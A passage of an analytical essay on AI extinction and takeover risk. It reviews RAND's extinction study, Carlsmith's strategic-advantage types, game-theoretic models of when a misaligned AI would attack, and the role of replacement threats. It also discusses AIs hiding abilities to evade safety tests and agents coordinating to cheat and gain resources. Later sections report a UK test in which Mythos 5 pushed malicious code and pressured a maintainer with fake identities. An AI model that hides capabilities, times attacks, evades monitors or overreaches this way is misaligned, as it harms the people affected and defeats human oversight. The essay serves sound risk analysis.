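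They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail without all four. He also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. The report adds that an attacker might combine methods, so that each would need to kill fewer people. A pathogen could leave more survivors, for example, if nuclear weapons then struck the places where they lived.

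RAND's results therefore support the claim that human extinction would be difficult to cause, but not that it is impossible, and the team's climate case counts against its starting hypothesis. The study also covers only threats that people already understand. A superintelligence might find others, so leaving them out probably makes survival look more likely than it is. Nobody can estimate by how much without some idea of what those threats are.

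RAND's researchers found that none of their three cases could lead to extinction by accident, but the Sable story suggests an exception to the requirement for a deliberate objective. It ends with an AI's industry overheating the planet as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, which resembles RAND's climate case without the intention to kill. This still requires an AI that controls a vast industry and that people can no longer stop.

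Sienicki and Sienicki approach the problem from the other direction. They don't examine particular weapons. They follow a chain of events from an initial failure, through its spread and the failure of people's attempts to stop it, to a catastrophe and then to a permanent outcome. They argue that disasters on this scale need no hostility or explicit intention to harm, and that each link in the chain requires its own evidence. They express the final risk as

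P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI causes or helps to cause, and E is any of their three permanent outcomes. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three after such a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20% and Q were 90%, permanent outcomes that follow a catastrophe would add two percentage points to the total risk. The last term covers outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control.

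Those figures are only an example, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates. The formula is true for any numbers, so we can't use it to work out how large the risk is. It does show how someone could expect an AI catastrophe and still think extinction unlikely. They would need a high Q, which is roughly what RAND's work on survivors supports for nuclear war and, less firmly, for disease.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that intelligence is not enough for an AI to have such effects. Its power also depends on how freely it can act, what resources it has, which decisions people let it make, and how well it coordinates with people and other systems. Proponents of the success premise can accept this, because they expect a superintelligence to obtain whatever it lacks by persuasion, trade or theft, as Sable does. But doing so takes time, and people may notice.

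### Control first, killing later

The strongest reply to RAND is that an AI would not have to begin by killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) points out that conquerors rarely do. In 1940 a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by whatever means it liked, taking as long as it needed.

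Conquest was harder than the Dutch example suggests, because a German army had already invaded and soldiers had died in the fighting. The occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies arrived from outside. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to intervene, but the AI would first have to overcome or deceive every major power, including several with nuclear weapons.

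One commenter objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked about extinction and not loss of control. But the Observatory's scenario also ends in extinction. The AI takes control first, which makes the killing much easier. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle for an attacker that has to act before people respond, but a much smaller one for an AI that already controls the world's factories, communications and weapons.

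A takeover might also leave some people alive. An AI in control might find people useful as workers or consider them too weak to be worth removing. It would gain little by tracking down the last few thousand people in places it had no use for. It might also care about people just enough to leave them some land. None of this would protect them if its industry made the whole planet uninhabitable. Their survival would depend on how much of the Earth the AI used and whether it made any effort to spare them.

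### Running the world without people

An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who keep it running. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Power stations need fuel and repair crews. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories in Taiwan, which rely on specialised machines and materials from many other countries. RAND's researchers concluded that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

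An AI that didn't mind being destroyed could ignore this problem, but only if its first attack killed everyone. If anyone survived, the AI couldn't pursue them after the power went out. Most AIs with long-term goals would also have a reason to avoid an attack that destroyed them.

An AI could replace the human economy gradually, keeping a few data centres going with solar panels and stored parts while robots built the rest. If it started with a million chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years. In that time, its robots would have to restore enough mining, manufacturing and power generation to make new chips and more robots. Nobody has built a set of machines that can do all this without human help.

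This dependence protects people only as long as their work is necessary, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND researchers warn that once millions of robots are in use, a software update alone could put them under a hostile AI's control. They also think that robots' benefits will outweigh their risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger. In both published scenarios, people build most of the robots before the AI turns against humanity. If people are going to build the robots anyway, an AI also has a reason to wait.

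People may come to depend on AI as well. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that still have the legal right and the physical means to switch off a system, but no workable way to run essential services without it. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on one AI, shutting it down could kill people. For a period, then, the AI and people might depend on each other. During that time the AI could not kill everyone without endangering itself, but it might be able to take over.

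### Tests of present-day models

No experiment can directly test whether a superintelligence that tried to kill humanity would be sure to succeed. But recent studies have measured how well AI systems can break into computer networks and help people with laboratory biology, two abilities that matter in the published scenarios.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute spent five months building the network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than an earlier network that a model first defeated in April.

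GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and that its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Both successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

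The task was easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. In an earlier report, the AI Security Institute listed active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts among the features its simulations lacked. With only twelve runs, all successful, the true success rate on this one network could be as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level.

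Even so, the result is good evidence for one early part of both scenarios. An AI with these skills and no safeguards could plausibly gain access to computers its makers had not given it, and the low cost means many copies could try many networks. The rapid improvement matters too, since a model from earlier the same year could not do it at all. But an AI planning a takeover would have to avoid discovery, and the test included nobody who could discover it. Controlling a power grid or a chip factory would also take much more than access to a company's network.

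Results are more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, "Elite". A superintelligence would presumably do much better, so these failures are better evidence of how far current models are from the abilities the success premise requires than of whether the premise is true.

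*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested a much more physical skill. It reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models from mid-2025 and one that could use the internet without them. Both groups attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory.

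The AI models made no significant difference. About 5% of the people with them completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

Models of that generation had already outperformed experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The trial suggests that such scores poorly predict what beginners can do with a model's help, perhaps because beginners don't know what to ask or lack the manual skill to follow the answer. This makes it less likely that a chatbot could quickly turn an untrained person into a capable biologist.

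The trial is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The models in it are more than a year old, and they only gave advice. Sable hires people who already have the necessary skills, and Consensus-1 has robots. An AI in either position would still have to get difficult physical work right, often with materials nobody had handled before, but it would not have to rely on beginners.

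## Rival AIs, human defences and the balance of power

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the defender as well as the attacker, so the success premise is a claim about the whole world at the time of the attack. A superintelligence that appeared tomorrow would face people who had never dealt with anything like it, but the same machine might fail in a world where thousands of almost equally capable AIs guarded computer networks and watched for signs of trouble.

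A group of AIs, or a single AI, has a decisive strategic advantage if its attempt to take over would succeed. This does not depend on intentions, so a perfectly friendly AI could have the advantage and never use it. There may be no exact moment when an AI acquires one, because success is a matter of probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests picturing a series of AIs, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

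### Four ways AIs could be strong enough

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. In the unilateral kind, a single AI could take over without help from any other AI, so disaster requires only that it tries. To prevent such an advantage, people would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any individual AI. This is easier if several developers advance at a similar pace and defensive technology keeps improving. It is much harder if one AI can copy and improve itself so quickly that it leaves the others behind.

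Carlsmith counts copies as a single AI if they share an origin and work towards the same results in the world. A million copies of one program that all worked towards the same future could therefore have a unilateral advantage. Two copies that each pursued only their own survival would count as two AIs, and so would AIs that had similar goals but came from different companies.

A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if no single AI could take over alone but the group could, and its members are able to act together. Disaster requires all of them to try to take over and to coordinate. People might prevent this by relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or by closely monitoring the channels AIs use to communicate.

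AIs have a short-term correlation advantage when people would lose control if enough AIs seized power within a short period, even without coordinating. For example, one AI might escape from a company and copy itself onto computers in one country, and an unrelated AI, possibly even an enemy of the first, might do the same elsewhere a few days later. A war or a natural disaster might give many AIs a good opportunity at once. One AI's visible attempt might also prompt others to act, either to share in the gains or because they expect people to tighten security afterwards. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is harder to avoid than one that depends on coordination, because cutting off communication between AIs would not prevent it.

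AIs have a long-term correlation advantage when people would lose control even if the AIs' separate attempts were spread over a long period. More AIs are likely to make an attempt in that time, but people also have more time to notice each attempt and recover. Carlsmith therefore considers this advantage easier to avoid than the short-term version.

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of recovery matters. Suppose each of 100 AIs has a 1% chance of escaping in any month, and people can cope with four escapes at once but not five. If the AIs act independently and people deal with every escape within the month, the chance of five or more escapes in a given month is about 0.3%. If a war raised each AI's chance of escaping to 5% for one month, the chance of five or more that month would be about 56%. If people needed a year to deal with each escape, even the original rate would almost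 certainly overwhelm them, because they could expect about eleven escapes a year.

### Guarding AIs with other AIs

The obvious way to stop one AI from dominating is to use other AIs to counter it. Keeping out a superhuman hacker might take a superhuman security system. People who can't understand what an AI assistant is doing might need a second AI to check its work, and a country facing an army run by AIs might need one of its own.

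Carlsmith points out a problem with this approach. Engineers may eventually build an AI so capable that only other powerful AIs can hold it in check. Using those AIs as guards might protect people from any single AI, but it could also let the AIs overpower people by working together, because the guards and the AI they guard would jointly hold most of the power.

This is not inevitable. Software that has no goals of its own, or technology that people can check for themselves, could do some of the guarding. Defence may be much easier than attack in some areas. The AIs that restrain one another may also be unable to communicate privately. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs only somewhat more capable than people. He is more doubtful about AIs whose interactions people could not follow, and he expects some group will eventually have a coordination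 advantage if development continues unabated.

People already live with a similar risk. No one person could take over the world, but the armed forces of many countries could overthrow their governments if enough soldiers agreed. Soldiers' values hold them back, but so do distrust, fear of punishment and the difficulty of organising a plot in secret. The last three might restrain AIs less. Copies of one program could easily trust each other and could exchange plans in seconds.

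AI agents have already organised themselves in ways their makers did not intend. *One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents at OpenAI that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Those agents ran inside one company, so the episode is weak evidence about rivals with conflicting goals, but it is a good reason not to assume that AIs will act independently of one another.

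### A bargain that leaves people out

Yudkowsky doubts that even real rivalry between superintelligences would protect anyone. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagined twenty of them with different goals and expected them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He argued that people could not join their agreements because people cannot reliably tell from a superintelligence's code what it will do.

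Yudkowsky gives a fuller version in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, in reply to those who hope that other AIs would stop a rogue one to preserve law and order. Suppose that several superintelligences want as much energy and raw material as they can get, and that none of them cares about people. They would all gain by dividing up the Earth, because leaving it alone would mean giving up materials and sunlight they could use. A deal is Pareto optimal when nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. He expects very capable bargainers to come close to such a deal, and one that spared the Earth would not be Pareto optimal in this situation.

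The argument depends heavily on the AIs' goals. Yudkowsky limits it to a world in which people "do not know how to align any" superintelligence. If even one of the AIs valued human survival, using up the Earth would make that AI worse off, so a deal that spared the planet could be Pareto optimal. That AI might also have to give up little to get such a deal, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. It could offer the others a small part of its share of resources elsewhere in return for people's safety.

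If each of twenty superintelligences had an independent 10% chance of caring enough about people, the chance that at least one did would be about 88%. But companies train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so a flaw in one would probably appear in others. If they all had the same flaws, the chance would be only 10%. A single friendly AI would also need enough power for the others to include it in the deal, and they could put pressure on it by threatening the people it cared about.

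Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that AIs can make binding agreements. Human rivals often can't. Two countries may fight even when both would prefer a settlement, because each hides its strength or expects the other to break its word later. Superintelligences might avoid this by inspecting each other's programs, or by building a new AI to carry out the agreement, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Nobody knows whether an AI made of billions of numbers could prove its intentions to a rival. If the AIs failed to agree, humans might be no safer, since a war between superintelligences could destroy much of what people need to live.

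People also have some bargaining power while they control most of the world's factories, power stations and weapons. During that time, a group of AIs would have to pay, deceive or fight them. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a later period, when people no longer have anything the AIs need.

Competition among AIs could harm people even if the AIs never agreed to act against humans. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a fairly stable world in which many AIs compete and cooperate. They might copy themselves until they had used all the available energy, which would make natural selection among them intense. An AI that set aside land and power for humans might be outcompeted by AIs that did not.

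### What a selfish AI might want from people

Other researchers expect self-interest to restrain an AI. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the University of Mississippi economist Thompson (2026) argues that an AI that cares nothing for people may still do better by leaving them something. The AI in his model aims to make paperclips and can either buy the zinc it needs from people or steal it. He works through four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

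In the most favourable case, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by cutting its electricity or internet access. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it prefers trading to stealing and being punished. People will carry out the threat only if doing so harms them less than tolerating the theft. The AI trades with them in that case, and otherwise steals because it knows the threat is empty.

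Thompson then makes the AI too strong for any government to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. People can move some of their mines to a rival's territory if the rival takes less from them. The local AI can steal everything now, gaining *S*, and receive only a small amount *s* in each later period because people have left. Or it can take a moderate amount *T* in every period, so that they stay. Its choice depends on its patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next period is worth to it compared with the same gain now. Taking *T* forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore restrains itself if

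δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI holds back when δ is at least two-thirds. At δ = 0.9, moderation is worth 400 and theft 190. At δ = 0.5, moderation is worth 80 and theft 110, so the AI takes everything.

The same condition applies when one AI has no effective rivals and people have nowhere to go. Here *s* is small because people who have lost everything have little reason, and perhaps little ability, to produce more. A patient AI taxes people instead of taking everything, and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler benefits from what his subjects produce. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that giving AIs only short-term goals to make them safer could make a powerful AI greedier.

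In the bleakest situation, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity and only one opportunity to take anything. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on. If the AI wants more, such as zinc, it has to pay in advance, because it can't steal what nobody has made. Suppose the zinc is worth *E* when it arrives, and the AI could earn *I* by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays when β ≥ I/E, where β measures its patience between payment and delivery. Otherwise people stay poor, and the AI leaves them alone as long as the little they have isn't worth stealing.

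Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But these are conditions for the AI to rob people, and none of his four situations lets it kill anyone. Even after it has taken everything, people remain to produce more. For people to survive, the AI must also gain more from keeping them alive than from using their land and energy for something else.

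Adding this option can reverse the effect of patience. Suppose the AI could remove people, at a one-time loss of *K*, and replace them with machines that produced *R* in every period. It would gain from doing so if (*R* − *T*)/(1 − δ) exceeded *K*. If *T* is 40, *R* is 50 and *K* is 200, an AI with δ = 0.9 would keep people, because the extra output is worth only 100 to it. An AI with δ = 0.99 would replace them, because the extra output is worth 1,000.

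Thompson has a partial answer, which economists call comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might gain by leaving zinc production to them and using its computing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. But the zinc would have to be worth more than the resources people used up. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers had tractors, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

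An AI that needed nothing from people might still harm them, for example by polluting the planet. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to do so the more damage it caused. This would work only if people owned something the AI wanted and could not take.

Even where people survive, most of these situations amount to a takeover, in which AIs rule and people hand over part of what they make. Thompson accepts that an unrivalled AI might enslave people and become a "rational slave-owner". His model is therefore a reason to doubt that everyone would die, so long as human work remains valuable. It gives much less reason to doubt that people would permanently lose control, and the one-try premise requires only that loss of control.

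### Making the world harder to attack

People can also change the balance of power by strengthening their own defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) noted that many approaches to AI risk focused on what AI systems can do and how companies release them. It proposed that society also build its ability to keep adapting as AI advances.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put this idea at the centre of a new research organisation, STABL. They expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected kind and want it to become central. If they are right, other defences could limit the damage from imperfect alignment, so it need not be fatal.

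In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is computer security. Early internet worms, programs that spread from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, test software automatically and repair it faster, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they became important to defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

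They make a similar argument about biology. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could help whether or not AI was involved. They prefer such measures to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that relies on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break. But they admit that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They think AI could shift the balance towards attackers again, with schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed.

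Most of these examples concern people who misuse AI, and measures against such misuse could make a hostile superintelligence more dangerous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups. They expect three of these groups, which include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, to help however AI develops. The fourth includes open releases of AI models and more competition between developers. They recommend it cautiously and concede that it might make a superintelligence harder to control. In Carlsmith's terms, having more developers would make it less likely that one AI could dominate, but would also increase the number of AIs that might join forces.

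The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks defences of this kind would fail against a much stronger enemy. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password will probably keep out everyone else, but Mossad will find another way in.

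According to the AI Futures Project, ordinary computer security works because defenders can assume that their own spam filter isn't plotting against them, and that attackers have fewer resources than a state and can't overturn the legal system that protects the victims. A hostile superintelligence might violate all of these assumptions. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem with foreign spies, so they check the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers, and alignment is the equivalent of that loyalty check for AI.

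This is a strong argument against relying on defences alone, but even Mossad sometimes fails. In 1997 its agents poisoned the Hamas leader Khaled Meshaal in Jordan. The Jordanians captured two of them, and Israel had to supply the antidote. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, but some defences do not depend on outwitting the attacker. A well-fitted mask with a good filter blocks most airborne virus particles, however cleverly the virus was designed, although a clever attacker would look for another route.

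Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that the danger of the second kind makes immediate investment in resilience necessary, to limit what an AI could attack. Some of that investment might make an otherwise permanent loss of control temporary, though still very expensive.

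The AI Futures Project agrees that controls on imperfectly aligned AIs are valuable while AIs are still close to human ability. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. In reality, the time gained would depend on how quickly AIs improved compared with the defences, and on whether people could trust the AIs that helped to build those defences.

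## When a misaligned AI would try, and whether failed attempts would come first

An AI with a good chance of winning might still have no reason to attack. It could be getting much of what it wants under human control, and it could lose all of that if an attack failed. The motive premise, that a superintelligence would try to kill everyone unless its alignment were good enough, therefore depends on what the AI already has as well as what it wants. The same considerations affect when it would try, and so whether people would see failed attempts before a successful one.

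### The odds at which an AI would try

Suppose winning is worth *W* to an AI, losing after an attempt is worth *L*, and continuing to comply is worth *S*. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. The AI does better by trying when this is more than *S*, which happens when

p > (S − L) / (W − L)

If *W* is 1 and *L* is 0, the threshold is *S*. An AI with *S* = 0.9 waits until its chance of success passes 90%. An AI with *S* = 0.2 gets little from complying, so it will try at any chance above 20%.

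An AI with modest goals has a high *S*. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) contrasts a limited goal, such as "have fun tonight", with an open-ended one, such as "maximize pleasure". An AI with the limited goal could get nearly everything it wanted without taking over, while an AI with the open-ended goal could always use more resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect companies to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals.

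Sharadin objects that seizing extreme power has downsides and may serve a goal no better than seeking a moderate amount. An AI might also do better by specialising in its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for an AI far superior to people, the downsides of takeover would be small and the benefits very large. Such an AI could also pursue power alongside its main task, just as people whose most urgent need is water still look after the rest of their health. This reply is convincing for an AI with *p* close to 1 and open-ended goals, but much less convincing for one that would have to risk a good position in a fight it might lose.

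The formula also assumes that the AI weighs its options. Training might instead produce a collection of habits triggered by different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a capable AI would probably still learn to plan, and that its habits could include seeking power. An AI that tried to seize power out of habit would probably fail more often than one that first estimated its chances.

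### How replacement brings an attempt forward

AI companies often replace a model within months, and a misaligned AI might expect its successor to have different goals. Suppose complying is worth 0.9 to the AI if it stays in use but only 0.1 if a newer model replaces it. With a 75% chance of replacement, *S* is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.3. The AI would then try once its chance of success rose above 30%, whereas without the risk of replacement it would wait for 90%.

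Replacement also makes it riskier to wait for better odds. An AI might have a 50% chance of success today and a 95% chance next year, but no chance if people replace it in the meantime. If the chance of replacement is 10%, waiting gives it about an 86% chance of success, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting gives it only a 38% chance, so it attacks now. Retraining would have the same effect if the AI expected retraining to change its goals.

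An AI would lose much less by being replaced if it expected its successor to want the same things. Similar training might give both models the same flaws, or the older one might deliberately pass on its goals, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. The prospect of replacement therefore gives an AI a reason to make an early attempt only if it expects to lose something by being replaced and can't prevent that loss more quietly.

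### Why a patient AI would give no warning

A well-informed AI would know that a failed attack could lead people to shut it down and search for others like it, and that its odds might improve as people gave it access to more systems and robots. It would therefore behave well, hide its abilities and attack only when it was almost sure to win. People would see no failed attempts before the successful one.

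This possibility limits what safety tests can show. After its 2025 tests for sabotage gave encouraging results, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that sophisticated models might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that its methods might not catch such models.

A long period without attacks would be only modest evidence that an AI is well aligned. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 50% chance of being well aligned, a 25% chance of being misaligned and patient, and a 25% chance of being misaligned and impatient. If an impatient AI would make a visible attempt within a year 80% of the time, a quiet year reduces the total chance of misalignment from 50% to 37.5%. But the chance that the AI is misaligned and patient rises from 25% to about 31%, because a quiet year makes it much less likely that the AI is impatient.

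Even a patient AI might sometimes fail. If it attacked as soon as its chance of success passed 90%, it would fail nearly one time in ten. To succeed every time, it would have to wait until it was nearly certain to win and be right about its chances.

### Why weaker AIs might fail first

Critics who expect warning shots, meaning failed or limited attacks that alert people before a fatal one, usually expect AIs to become dangerous gradually. In their view, many AIs would have a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of taking over before any was almost certain to succeed. If some of these AIs were impatient or expected to be replaced, they might try anyway, and most of those attempts would fail.

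Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Asterisk, presses this point in her response to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book. She accepts that her review overstated the book's assumptions about sudden progress, but maintains that its scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. If a single training run raised an AI's chance of success from 1% to 99%, no AI would be in the range where attempts are tempting but usually fail. It would be surprising if none tried too soon when the same rise took five years and a dozen models.

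Early failed attempts are more likely if AIs misjudge their own chances. If a hundred AIs each had a 50% chance of success but estimated that chance imperfectly, the first to attack would probably be one that had badly overestimated it. A very capable AI might know this and allow for it. The weaker AIs that came before it, which are the ones that matter for an early warning, would be less likely to do so.

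Competition could also give an AI a reason not to wait. An AI that expected a rival to take over next month would have a low *S* even if people treated it well. It might accept poor odds now because it expected worse odds later.

Both predictions could be right about different AIs. Impatient ones might fail in public while patient ones watched and learned how people responded. If people then deleted or retrained every AI they caught, the remaining AIs would include the well-aligned ones and any misaligned ones that were good at waiting. Failed attempts would therefore show that the danger was real, but people couldn't conclude that it was over just because the attempts had stopped.

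### Why peace could pay both sides

War destroys things that either side could have used, so both can gain by settling instead. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard model of this idea to AIs about as powerful as humanity. The two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1, and a war destroys a fraction *d* of it. If the AI's chance of victory is *p* and its present share is *q*, it prefers war only when

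p(1 − d) > q

This is the threshold formula with *W* = 1 − *d*, *L* = 0 and *S* = *q*. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.4 of the original pot from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

Goldstein nevertheless thinks that AIs and humans would be unusually likely to fight, partly because they might disagree about who would win. If the AI thought it had an 80% chance and humans put their own chance at 70%, they would expect war to get them 0.64 and 0.56 of the pot. Those shares add up to more than the whole pot, so no split could satisfy both. Such disagreement could arise because AI abilities are hard to measure, there are no past wars between AIs and humans to learn from, and either side might bluff. Some people might also refuse to bargain because they assume machines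 will always obey.

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) show more generally in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. An AI that hid its abilities to avoid attention would create this problem.

The other main obstacle is that neither side may be able to trust the other's promises. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a pot worth 1 in each of two periods, and the AI's chance of winning a war is 10% now but will be 95% in the next period. A war destroys a fifth of the pot, and the winner keeps the rest in both periods. Humans who attack now can expect 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 now. In the next period the AI could expect 0.76 from fighting, so humans would have to leave it at least that much and could keep at most 0.24. Their total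 from peace would be at most 1.24, so they do better by attacking. The AI might promise to take less later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had become strong. If it foresaw the attack, it might strike first.

In Goldstein's account, humans are the side losing power. A model that expects to be replaced is in a similar position, because its chance of victory will soon fall to zero and it can't rely on people to protect its interests afterwards. The prospect of losing power also makes an off-switch hard to bargain over, since an AI that agreed to one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

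Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how quickly they grow and giving AIs a part in democratic institutions. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose basic private-law rights for AIs, so that a misaligned AI could gain more from trade than from violence. Such rights would raise *S* in the threshold formula, but Salib and Goldstein identify many ways a catastrophic conflict could still arise.

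Raising *S* from 0.2 to 0.9 gives an AI much less reason to gamble, but it also means that any attempt the AI does make will have at least a 90% chance of success by its own estimate. People would probably face fewer attacks but also get fewer warnings. This is clearly better for people if the AI's chance of success never reaches 90%, because then it never attacks.

A superintelligence would be much harder to satisfy. If it were certain to win and the war would destroy only 5% of the resources at stake, it would accept no less than 95% of them in a settlement. The less the war would destroy, the closer that minimum would be to everything. Goldstein therefore leaves out AIs vastly stronger than people. His model is most useful for the period before superintelligence, when a settlement might prevent early attempts and give people more time.

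### The UK test incident

On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had been testing AI agents in a cybersecurity exercise where they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that its model Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, out of 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour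 of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

The agents were trying to complete the exercise, not to take over. Success would have brought them closer to a piece of data but would not have given them lasting control of anything. None of them tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack the institute's systems. A few connected actions accounted for most of the trouble, and the institute had made some runs harder by giving the agents faulty instructions.

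To find out why this had happened, the institute's researchers replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person. They think it probably favoured conclusions that allowed it to finish the task.

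They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated.

These findings somewhat support the prediction of early failures. Mythos 5 didn't wait until it was sure to succeed, and people saw it fail. If similar models ever pursued power with the same persistence, people would probably see some of their early attempts too. But cutting corners on a task is very different from attacking humanity, and a model that is reckless about the first might still be cautious about the second.

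Other results are less reassuring. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Newer Anthropic models and two of OpenAI's mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because an attack looks difficult is likely to attack more often as it becomes more capable.

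The newer Anthropic models behaved much better, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, though Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising tests. A patient, misaligned AI would produce the same improvement in scores.

### METR's review of Anthropic's models

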